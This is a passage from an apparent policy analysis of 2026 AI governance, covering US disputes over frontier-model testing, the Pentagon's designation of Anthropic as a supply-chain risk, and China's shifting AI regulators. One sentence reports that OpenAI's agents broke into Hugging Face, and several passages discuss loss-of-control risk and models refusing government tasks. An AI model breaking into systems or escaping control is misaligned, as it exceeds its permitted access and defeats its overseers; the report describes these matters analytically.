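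About a week after the signing, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The Journal reported that some of their colleagues were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national-security memo from the same period also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

### The case for each side

Security officials had a good argument about cyberattacks. To judge whether a model makes an attacker much more dangerous, a tester needs to know what skilled attackers can already do, and much of that is secret. CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information, as Kahn points out, or the advanced skills found in parts of the security agencies.

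The argument is weaker for other dangers. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, notes that AI companies also worry about models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality. He concludes that intelligence agencies should help assess models but not control the whole process.

Commerce officials answered that they already had a robust evaluation system and well-qualified specialists. They also predicted that if the work moved to intelligence agencies, companies would stop cooperating and other countries would regard the testing as a weapon. The Next Web is the only source for this prediction, and it does not name the officials.

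The reasoning is still plausible. A voluntary scheme gives the government only as much access as developers choose to grant. The NSA attacks networks as well as defending them, so a developer that hands over a model cannot be sure the agency will report every software flaw it finds using the model. A foreign bank that uses American software would have the same worry. But there is no sign so far that any developer has withdrawn from testing because the NSA gained influence. OpenAI asked the administration to preserve CAISI's power and give it more resources, which suggests that companies prefer the civilian centre. This may be partly because a small civilian centre is less likely to delay a release.

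Sacks objected to the testing no matter who did it. He feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system in practice, slow American releases and be easy for a future administration to make compulsory. In May he told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months. In his view, the government should therefore strengthen its computer systems and worry less about what American companies do.

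If American developers were six months ahead, a 90-day wait could use up half of their lead, but a 30-day wait only a sixth. The loss would be smaller if government testers worked at the same time as the developer's own. Longer reviews would also leave more models under test at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who counted six model releases in one three-month period. At that rate, about six models would be under test at any time with 90-day reviews, compared with two with 30-day reviews. CAISI would struggle to handle six on its small budget.

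However, Sacks's six-month estimate can also support early access. To fix a bank's security flaws before attackers have a powerful model, someone has to use a similar model to look for those flaws first. The trusted-partner scheme exists for that purpose. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against reviews that only delay a release than against early access for defenders.

Frazier and Rozenshtein add that without an order, officials would still interfere, but without stable rules. Kahn reports that the White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that the scheme also had drawbacks, because officials who help choose trusted partners can favour some companies over others.

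Some of Trump's supporters wanted the order to go much further. Days before the cancelled ceremony, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others asked him to make testing and approval compulsory. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that 79% of Republican voters favoured government tests before release.

### Three accounts of the camps

Reporters have divided the people in this dispute in different ways.

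| Account | Camps | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web, May | Commerce; national-security officials; pro-industry aides | Mostly earlier press reports | Weakest: leaks retold at second hand |
| The Daily Beast, relaying Politico, May | Sacks for less regulation; Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his technology chief Emil Michael for more caution; Wiles and Bessent in the middle | Anonymous White House officials | Weak: an anonymous leak, also at second hand |
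| The Wall Street Journal in Hindustan Times, September | Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross for more scrutiny; Sacks, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang for a light touch | Unnamed people, plus public remarks by Trump and Sacks | Better: an anonymous leak with some support on the record |

TechCentral.ie (2026), which also relays Politico, attributes the second account's description of three camps to two senior White House officials. The Post's original story likewise relied on two people for the ODNI proposal. Two sources is thin support for either claim, but formal acts support parts of both accounts. The June order reduced Commerce to a consulting role and gave Bessent's department a leading one.

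The accounts differ mainly because they cover different questions. The Next Web describes a contest over which agency should test, so it treats Commerce as a separate camp. Politico and the Journal describe a dispute over how strict the government should be, and neither lists Commerce among the camps. None of the accounts shows whether Commerce officials would have been strict or lenient had they kept the job of testing.

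The Journal's story also came out almost four months later, and some positions may have shifted. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which made officials more afraid of models that escape control. But the change may be smaller than it looks, because one of Politico's sources had already described Wiles in May as "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road". The Journal could place her in the stricter camp in September because it did not count Hegseth, who had wanted more than she did.

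Cairncross is the hardest to place. His office wanted the intelligence agencies to do the testing, Politico's source described him as caught between Sacks and Hegseth, and the Journal grouped him with Bessent. He and Bessent both wanted closer scrutiny of AI models, but they were rivals and disagreed about who should run it. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) had described similar complaints from Bessent in May.

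According to all three accounts, people close to the industry opposed new oversight. The two that name individuals place Sacks among the opponents and Bessent among the supporters of at least a voluntary review. These are the most reliable parts of the accounts, because Sacks has publicly argued for light regulation and the June order shows the Treasury's larger role.

### From the summer to November

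The agencies had until 1 August to produce the benchmark and the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They finished the framework that month but did not make it public. According to the Brennan Center, the administration had cut the staff of CISA, one of the three agencies in charge, by a third.

Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House also left open-weight models out of the voluntary testing. Anyone can download and run such a model, so its developer cannot take it back after release, which makes testing before release more valuable than it is for other models. Cairncross had argued for closer security review, but in August he said that the administration wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI, which the review did not cover.

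A more ambitious plan failed in the same period. Demis Hassabis of Alphabet, Google's parent company, proposed an industry-funded body to set standards, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk told Trump that such a body could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to the plan, which frustrated some of his aides, according to the Journal's September story. In September he said that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president".

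On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles among its members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. The group therefore includes people from every camp in Politico's account.

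The group's 120 days end around 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. It will examine AI risks and how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, but officials expect it to leave managing risk mainly to the industry. Trump can extend the group's work or give its functions to an agency.

Clayton's appointment gave him the task of coordinating AI policy, but the reported charter does not create a centre in his office to test models. He also became intelligence director only in August, about three months after the ODNI proposal became public. His appointment therefore does not show that the proposal succeeded.

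Trump has also asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on AI risks, according to the Associated Press's November story on the testing centre. Sacks, a leading opponent of government testing, co-chairs the council and so has a role in two official studies of the dangers. The council has other members, and its report may still be frank, but Sacks will be able to influence which risks it treats as serious enough for government action.

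The testing centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was meanwhile moving closer to the White House. Under the plan Reuters relayed in October, three of its senior officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre around April. If so, Cairncross already had a share in running CAISI when his office proposed in May that a new evaluation centre be set up elsewhere. Either the invitation gave him little real control, or he thought CAISI unsuitable even with his own people in charge.

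By November, CAISI staff were reportedly answering to the White House informally. Critics told the Associated Press that political officials could change or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more attention and money. Either could happen while the centre has no permanent director and publishes nothing, and people outside the government cannot check whether anyone has altered a finding.

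### What the dispute changed

As a result of the dispute, the NSA director now decides which models count as covered, and CAISI no longer publishes its assessments. In August members of Congress began asking why. Outside researchers used to be able to compare CAISI's published results with the developers' claims, but they cannot do this with a classified benchmark.

Testing is still voluntary, and no agency gained the power to block a release. The months of argument probably changed the agencies' position more than the companies'.

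### Whether the president decided

The events of May and June give some support to the view that the leader decides. Departments bargained for weeks to produce a text, which Trump rejected in a morning. Wiles and Bessent, two of his most powerful officials, had to persuade him again. The Hassabis plan also failed once he withheld his agreement.

Trump's preferences may not have changed between 21 May, when he rejected the draft order, and 2 June, when he signed a revised version. He may have preferred a voluntary 30-day scheme to no order, and no order to a 90-day scheme. If so, he rejected the draft because the period was too long and signed once officials had shortened it. One of Axios's sources gave a simpler reason for the delay, that Trump "just hates regulation", but this does not explain why he signed twelve days later.

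Frazier and Rozenshtein offer a less flattering explanation, that policy depends on whoever spoke to the president last. This is closer to Allison's governmental politics model, in which the outcome depends on who has access to the decision. Sacks's conduct also fits that model. He praised the signed order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), published by the partisan site NewsBusters. But the draft he had helped to stop contained the same prohibition. Either the shorter period satisfied him, or he chose not to publicly oppose an order Trump had signed.

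These explanations mostly concern whether there should be an order and how much the government should ask of companies. They do not explain why the NSA received the authority that Commerce had hoped to keep. That provision was already in the draft and stayed in after the reversal, and none of the reported telephone calls dealt with it. White House aides had the May announcement removed and told CAISI to stop publishing, but no report attributes either instruction to Trump.

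Treating the president as the only actor therefore explains fairly well why American testing is voluntary. It is much less useful for predicting which agency does the testing or whether the public sees the results. Evidence that Trump himself chose the NSA over CAISI would considerably weaken this conclusion.

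## United States: the Pentagon, the NSA and the dispute with Anthropic

The NSA, whose director decides which models count as "covered", is part of the Pentagon, which spent much of 2026 removing Anthropic's models from its own systems. The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about limits on how the armed forces may use AI, though the armed forces already had some limits of their own.

### The military's own rules

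The main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition covers a drone that searches a valley and picks a tank to attack, but not one that a soldier sends against a tank she has chosen.

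The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise human judgement over the use of force and, with some exceptions, that senior officials review such weapons. It also requires controls that trained operators can easily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Anyone who authorises or operates these weapons must follow the law of war. Outsiders know little about how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes how reporters spent months asking about the reviews and learned little.

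The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, telling the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if it shortened testing. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no updated directive appears to have become public by late November.

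The Pentagon's rules for AI in general are weaker. A 2021 memo set out six principles for responsible AI, including continuous monitoring, but it was not binding. In January 2026 the Pentagon said in a new memo that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", and in September Hegseth announced a separate command for autonomous warfare.

In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and that three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches the principles had filled three of its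 ten posts. Ten projects are too few to show how common these failings are. The empty posts are better evidence of the leadership's priorities, because the Pentagon told the auditors it was unlikely to fill them.

### The contract and the two red lines

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company wanted the contract to prohibit using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

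Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he had offered a compromise in which the Pentagon would acknowledge in writing the laws and policies that already restrict both uses. Anthropic answered that the offer included legal wording that let the military disregard those limits, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The two sides disagreed because a contract that only restates current policy stops protecting anyone when the policy changes.

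On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not agree "in good conscience". The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out where necessary. Hegseth wrote on X that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that several civilian agencies obeyed at once. One was the health department, which had given Claude to all its staff two months earlier.

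Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk in early March. A memo dated 6 March ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had to stop using the products in work for the Pentagon. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer who signed the memo, could exempt only critical operations with "no viable alternative". American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran at the time.

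### The Pentagon's case and the replies

The Pentagon mainly argues that a software company should not decide which lawful uses the military may make of its product. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws that bind the armed forces, and courts can enforce those laws, but nobody elects Anthropic's executives. If they can forbid a lawful use, they have a say in defence policy that no law gave them. In a statement quoted in KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command".

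Another, practical argument is that a developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, whereas a missile maker cannot stop its missiles from hitting a certain target after the sale. A commander who relies on the model may discover the refusal during an operation. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces a November CNBC interview in which Michael said that Anthropic's terms also excluded battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that such terms make the company a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain, which consists largely of weapons developers. His list is longer than the two red lines that Amodei described, so either the disagreement was wider than it appeared in February, or Michael was citing terms that Anthropic had been willing to waive for the military.

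Amodei replied that his exceptions covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. He also argued that AI is not yet precise enough to choose human targets without human input, and that it allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee. If he is right about surveillance law, "all lawful purposes" now permits more than it did when Congress wrote the statutes, although neither voters nor legislators chose the change. The Pentagon could answer that Congress should change the law.

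Pentagon officials also said the limits were unnecessary, because the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans and internal policy already restricts fully autonomous weapons. The argument about weapons became weaker in June, about three months after the talks collapsed, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove barriers from Directive 3000.09, the main policy in question. Because the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, it is a poor substitute for a limit in a contract, at least for a supplier that doesn't trust future versions.

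OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic. However, the description is OpenAI's own, and a clause that bars only what the law already bars would place no new limits on the Pentagon.

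Many critics accept that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers but object to the penalty. The Pentagon could buy elsewhere if it disliked Anthropic's terms, and by May it had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The designation also restricted what other companies could use. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former government technologist, called it "massive overreach" that would make it harder for the military to buy the best technology.

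### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that define the term differently. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The National Law Review explains why the outcomes differed.

| | Procurement law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713) | Military procurement law (10 U.S.C. 3252) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "Any person" | "An adversary" |
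| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of a product | Sabotage or subversion |
| Court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Federal district court in San Francisco |
| Ruling | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September | Set aside, 27 August |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that a company openly enforcing its contract terms is not an adversary committing sabotage. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company for its criticism (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her order still let the Pentagon stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

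The Washington case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and they did not dispute Lin's reading of the other law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

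By then, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and possible updates, and on past cases where Claude had refused government tasks. Anthropic had since resolved those cases.

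This reading of "manipulate" could apply to many products. A drone maker that programs its aircraft to stay away from airports, for example, also limits customers' freedom for the sake of safety. Before designating a company, the secretary would still have to find a significant national-security risk and determine that no less intrusive remedy was available, but the majority deferred a good deal to Hegseth on both points. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

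Anthropic filed the rehearing petition on 13 October. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported it. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

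Until it does, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. A company that makes both missiles and accounting software could still use Claude for the accounting software. This restriction is much narrower than the ban on all commercial activity that Hegseth announced in February. The ruling also does not exclude Anthropic from civilian agencies.

### The NSA keeps Mythos

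While Pentagon lawyers argued in court that Anthropic's products were a danger to national security, the NSA was using Mythos, the company's most powerful model. In April Amodei met White House officials to discuss giving other agencies access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. Trump had told every agency to stop using the company's technology less than two months earlier.

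The most detailed account is *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), which the website ChinaTechNews republished in August. The article almost certainly comes from The New York Times, since it includes the newspaper's disclosure that it has sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Senior NSA officials argued that losing access to the Mythos model would make it far harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's own systems. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

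The NSA's argument for an exception is strongest if no other model can do the same work. An unnamed Pentagon official told the newspaper that the military had the world's most advanced AI despite the ban, and had integrated a new Google model within four days of its release. Fast access to Google's models does not show that they find flaws as well as Mythos does. But the NSA's argument should weaken as other developers catch up, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close to Mythos in the spring.

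The NSA may not have defied anyone. Davies's memo allowed exemptions for critical work that had no alternative, and defending Pentagon networks could qualify. In May Michael himself said that Mythos's ability to find and patch flaws made it "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. The Pentagon's leadership may have agreed to the exception. But NSA officials had to argue for it, which suggests that people inside the department disagreed over what the ban should cover.

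The White House could also take the access away, and DiMolfetta reported that it did so for parts of the NSA in June, despite the agency's usefulness to the Pentagon.

### The Air Force letters

Contractors received conflicting instructions over the summer. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Chinese-language report relaying an exclusive by the military news site Breaking Defense. A ChinaTechNews article describes an Air Force letter that set the same deadline and warned many of the country's biggest military contractors that they could lose all their Pentagon business. Within a month, the contractors learned that they could ignore the instruction for now.

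The evidence for the July instruction is good, because Breaking Defense obtained the memo. The newspaper is the only source for the withdrawal, and it does not report who ordered it or why. The NSA's objections may have contributed, but the article mentions them alongside the withdrawal without reporting that they caused it. Contractors may also have said that they could not find every trace of Claude in their software in time. Lin's final ruling cannot be the reason, because it came later in August.

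The deadlines had become confused. The 180 days counted from Davies's memo ended on 2 September, one day after the Air Force's deadline. But on 11 September the Pentagon was still preparing to move its classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

After the September ruling, a spokesperson said that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Michael gave a narrower answer in November when asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. He said it did not use Claude for "war activities", supply-chain activities or the things that Anthropic refused to do, which does not rule out other uses. Neither statement mentions Mythos or the NSA.

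Hegseth therefore got most of what he ordered, somewhat late. An analyst who assumed that the Pentagon would carry out his decision would have correctly predicted the removal of Claude, but not the use of Mythos or the instructions to contractors that later ceased to apply. Those instructions probably cost some contractors money without benefiting the government.

### Why the same leaders wanted tighter control of release

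Politico reported that Hegseth and Michael, who fought Anthropic's limits, were the more cautious camp in the dispute over testing. The Daily Beast quoted an unnamed official who called them "AI hawks who are afraid of it" and said they wanted to keep China from getting powerful models. Another official said Hegseth thought the planned order on voluntary testing did not go far enough.

The two positions look compatible once "AI safety" is separated into the four questions on which agencies can differ.

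| Question | Hegseth and Michael | NSA officials |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous are frontier models? | Dangerous if hostile users or China obtain them | Powerful enough that they might break into protected foreign networks |
| Who should test them? | The government, reportedly with more power than the voluntary scheme gave it | The NSA already had a central role |
| What limits should the state accept on its own use? | Law and internal policy, but no supplier's veto | No known public position |
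| How should the US compete with China? | Adopt AI quickly across the armed forces and keep the best models from China | Keep Mythos, whoever makes it |

Neither Hegseth nor the NSA officials wanted the military to use less AI. They disagreed about means, mainly in the last row of the table. Hegseth was willing to give up a supplier to establish that suppliers do not set terms, while the officials thought this was not worth losing the supplier's best model.

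The leaders may support both testing before release and contracts for all lawful uses because both give the government more control. Testing lets officials decide who else may have a dangerous model, and the contracts stop the developer from deciding what officials may do with it. Competition with China would also explain both positions, since the United States increases its advantage by keeping a model from a rival and by removing limits on how its own forces use it.

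Lin's ruling supports a less principled explanation for part of the dispute, that officials wanted to punish a critic. An official may sincerely object to suppliers' limits and also choose a harsher penalty for a company that has embarrassed him. If OpenAI's contracts contain binding limits that go beyond current law, the Pentagon was not objecting to suppliers' limits in principle, and its treatment of Anthropic needs another explanation.

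The leaders' positions are compatible as long as the danger comes from other people using a model. They would be much harder to reconcile if testers found that a model did not reliably follow instructions. Officials who wanted to delay its release for that reason would have to explain why the military could safely let it choose targets.

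## China: regulators, planners and science officials

Since 2017, the lead on Chinese AI policy has moved from the science ministry (MOST) to the internet regulator (CAC), and then partly to the economic planners at the NDRC. Each move changed how much growth the government would give up to keep political control over the technology.

### How the lead moved

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led the work, mainly by directing money to research and setting up advisory committees. Singer and Sheehan describe a period of heavy investment and very little regulation, in which China's share of global equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% to 48% in one year. In 2021 a committee linked to MOST published non-binding ethical norms under which humans should always keep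 control of AI.

The CAC's rise began around 2017, when algorithms were choosing the news each user saw in ByteDance's apps and the party feared losing its ability to set the public agenda. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) traces how this worry led to the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on deepfakes in 2022. Companies had to register their algorithms and explain how they had trained them. The 2021 rules also banned excessive price discrimination and protected delivery workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm, so the CAC's concerns went beyond political content. Growth was a lower priority in these years, and MOST signed neither set of rules.

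The CAC finished the deepfake rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The release made Chinese developers look far behind. The United States had just restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and youth unemployment there reached 21.3% the following June. The leadership apparently responded by giving the NDRC its unannounced role as coordinator. Sheehan has heard, but not confirmed, that one of the commission's vice-chairs leads a working group for this purpose. The CAC kept drafting the rules, but it now had to deal with an agency whose main job is economic growth.

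Singer and Sheehan infer from this history that Chinese leaders generally loosen control when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. Until 2025, leaders' confidence in Chinese technology and the strength of the economy rose and fell together. Then the developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, which restored confidence in Chinese AI while the economy stayed weak. The pattern gives no clear forecast for that combination, and it rests on only three earlier periods, which is weak support for any forecast. Singer and Sheehan named no lead agency for the new period.

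### The generative AI measures of 2023

The CAC published its draft rules for generative AI under only its own name on 11 April 2023. Three months later, it issued the final version with six other agencies, a turnaround that The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) calls unusually quick. The law firms Slaughter and May, in *Full steam ahead*, and Cooley, in *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), describe some of the main changes from the draft.

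| Subject | April draft | July final text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Left some doubt about research without a public product | Exempts organisations that do not offer a service to the public in China | Slaughter and May |
| Training data | Providers must ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" | Providers must take effective measures to improve the data and strengthen the same four qualities | Sheehan; final text, Article 7 |
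| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable | Sheehan; final text, Article 4 |
| Users' identity | Providers must check it | No such duty | Cooley |
| Profiling of users | Restricted | No such restriction | Cooley |
| Political content | Must embody "Core Socialist Values" | Same duty | Sheehan; final text, Article 4 |
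| Algorithm registry | Providers must file | Providers must file if their service can sway public opinion or mobilise people | Sheehan; final text, Article 17 |
| Help for the industry | No separate section | A new section backs innovation, and the text gives development and security "equal importance" | Slaughter and May |

The most important change is in the rows on training data and generated content, where the final text requires companies to make an effort rather than guarantee a result. Under the draft, a company that trained its chatbot on a billion web pages would have broken the rules, because some of those pages are bound to be false. Under the final text, it can comply by filtering its data and showing that it did so. The exemption also matters because it lets a laboratory train and study a model without following the measures, as long as it doesn't offer the model to the Chinese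 public.

Other changes were smaller than they look. The CAC dropped the identity check from the new measures, but this probably made little difference, because the 2022 deepfake rules already covered most generative AI and require users to register under their real names.

The duties about political content, which matter most to the CAC, remained. The CAC's standards body, TC260, then wrote technical documents telling developers how to comply. Singer and Sheehan say the result is still highly burdensome but clearer. Companies registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

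Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) list the agencies that signed the final text, in this order:

1. Cyberspace Administration of China
2. National Development and Reform Commission
3. Ministry of Education
4. Ministry of Science and Technology
5. Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)
6. Ministry of Public Security
7. National Radio and Television Administration

The NDRC is the only agency on this list that had not signed any of the CAC's earlier documents on algorithms, going by the signatories that Sheehan records. This fits the view that the planners joined to protect growth. However, the CAC usually adds co-signatories when it finalises a draft, because it wants their support and help with enforcement. The NDRC's signature therefore shows that it accepted the final text, but not that it fought for the changes.

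The duties that became lighter were mostly those that cost developers money, while the political duties stayed. An economic planner would have wanted these changes, but so would Baidu and the scholars who objected to the draft, so the pattern doesn't show whose influence led to them. Duan and colleagues credit public feedback. The top leadership may also have made its wishes clearer over those three months. In the same week as the final text, Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, reported that China's second-ranking leader had publicly supported the big technology companies.

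The CAC may even have planned the retreat, opening with the strictest version it could defend to leave room for concessions. The two texts show that the CAC was willing to publish a standard no developer could meet, and that three months later the government settled on one developers could meet. Finding out who asked for any particular clause would require the ministries' comments on the draft or the versions in between.

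### From political content to loss of control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who supports "AI *anquan*" may be thinking of censorship, hacking or a system that escapes human control, so readers learn more about a Chinese document from its list of risks than from its title.

That list has grown at the CAC. One reason may be that chatbots threatened censorship less than officials had feared. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot answers one person at a time. If it produces something forbidden about Taiwan, only that person sees it, whereas a social media post can reach millions. They also think officials have become more confident that they can control what Chinese models produce. Regulators who worry less about content have more time for other dangers, although no official has given this as the reason.

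The main sign of the change is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which treats loss of human control as an extreme risk. TC260 published it in September 2025 with CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, which also works under the CAC. The framework is only guidance, but according to Sheehan, it now serves as the plan for new batches of technical standards. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety and security, WG9, which is drafting many of these standards.

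Standards of this kind can become requirements in practice. The 2023 measures were short and general, and TC260's documents specified what developers should test before release. If standards on loss of control follow the same route, a developer might have to show, for example, that an AI agent stops when its user tells it to. Sheehan thinks WG9 is likely to become central to how China deals with the risks of frontier models, but the group is new, and someone would still need to enforce any standard it writes.

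MOST's advisers had put human control into their ethical norms four years before Framework 2.0. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the State Council, chaired their committee. The idea therefore reached the government early through the science ministry, which then lost most of its role in regulation, and returned through the CAC, which could write binding rules. The CAC also moved closer to other agencies' work by taking up cyberattacks. MIIT runs its own database of software flaws, and the security ministries have an interest in cyberattacks too.

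### The contest over a safety institute

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023. A year later the Biden administration was about to host the first meeting of an international network of them. Foreign contacts told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation, according to Sheehan, and several leading Chinese researchers began pressing the government for one.

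Candidates for a Chinese AI safety institute soon appeared. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes new institutions opening in Beijing and Shanghai and websites claiming to represent such an institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September he showed a United Nations audience a slide with a similar name on it. Meanwhile, parts of the bureaucracy were competing to control whatever emerged.

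No institution won outright, and CnAISDA, the association launched in Paris in February 2025, brings together Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, two research bodies under MIIT and others. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 employees.

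Singer and colleagues think the government liked the loose form because it let officials avoid choosing a winner and join foreign discussions without imposing new tests on Chinese developers. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* offers another explanation, that the research institutions had no common leadership and the government had perhaps not made up its mind. Both may be right. If no bidder can defeat the others and no senior leader intervenes, an association that includes most of them is an obvious solution. But Canada, France and India had also spread the job over several existing organisations, so the form alone does not prove that Chinese institutions fought over the role.

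CnAISDA's place in the government is uncertain too. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote that it had government support but did not say which department gave it. Singer and colleagues suggested that it might be the NDRC. Sheehan and others were later told that the association is under the NDRC, though not formally part of the government. These two accounts are not independent, since Singer and Sheehan work together at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington.

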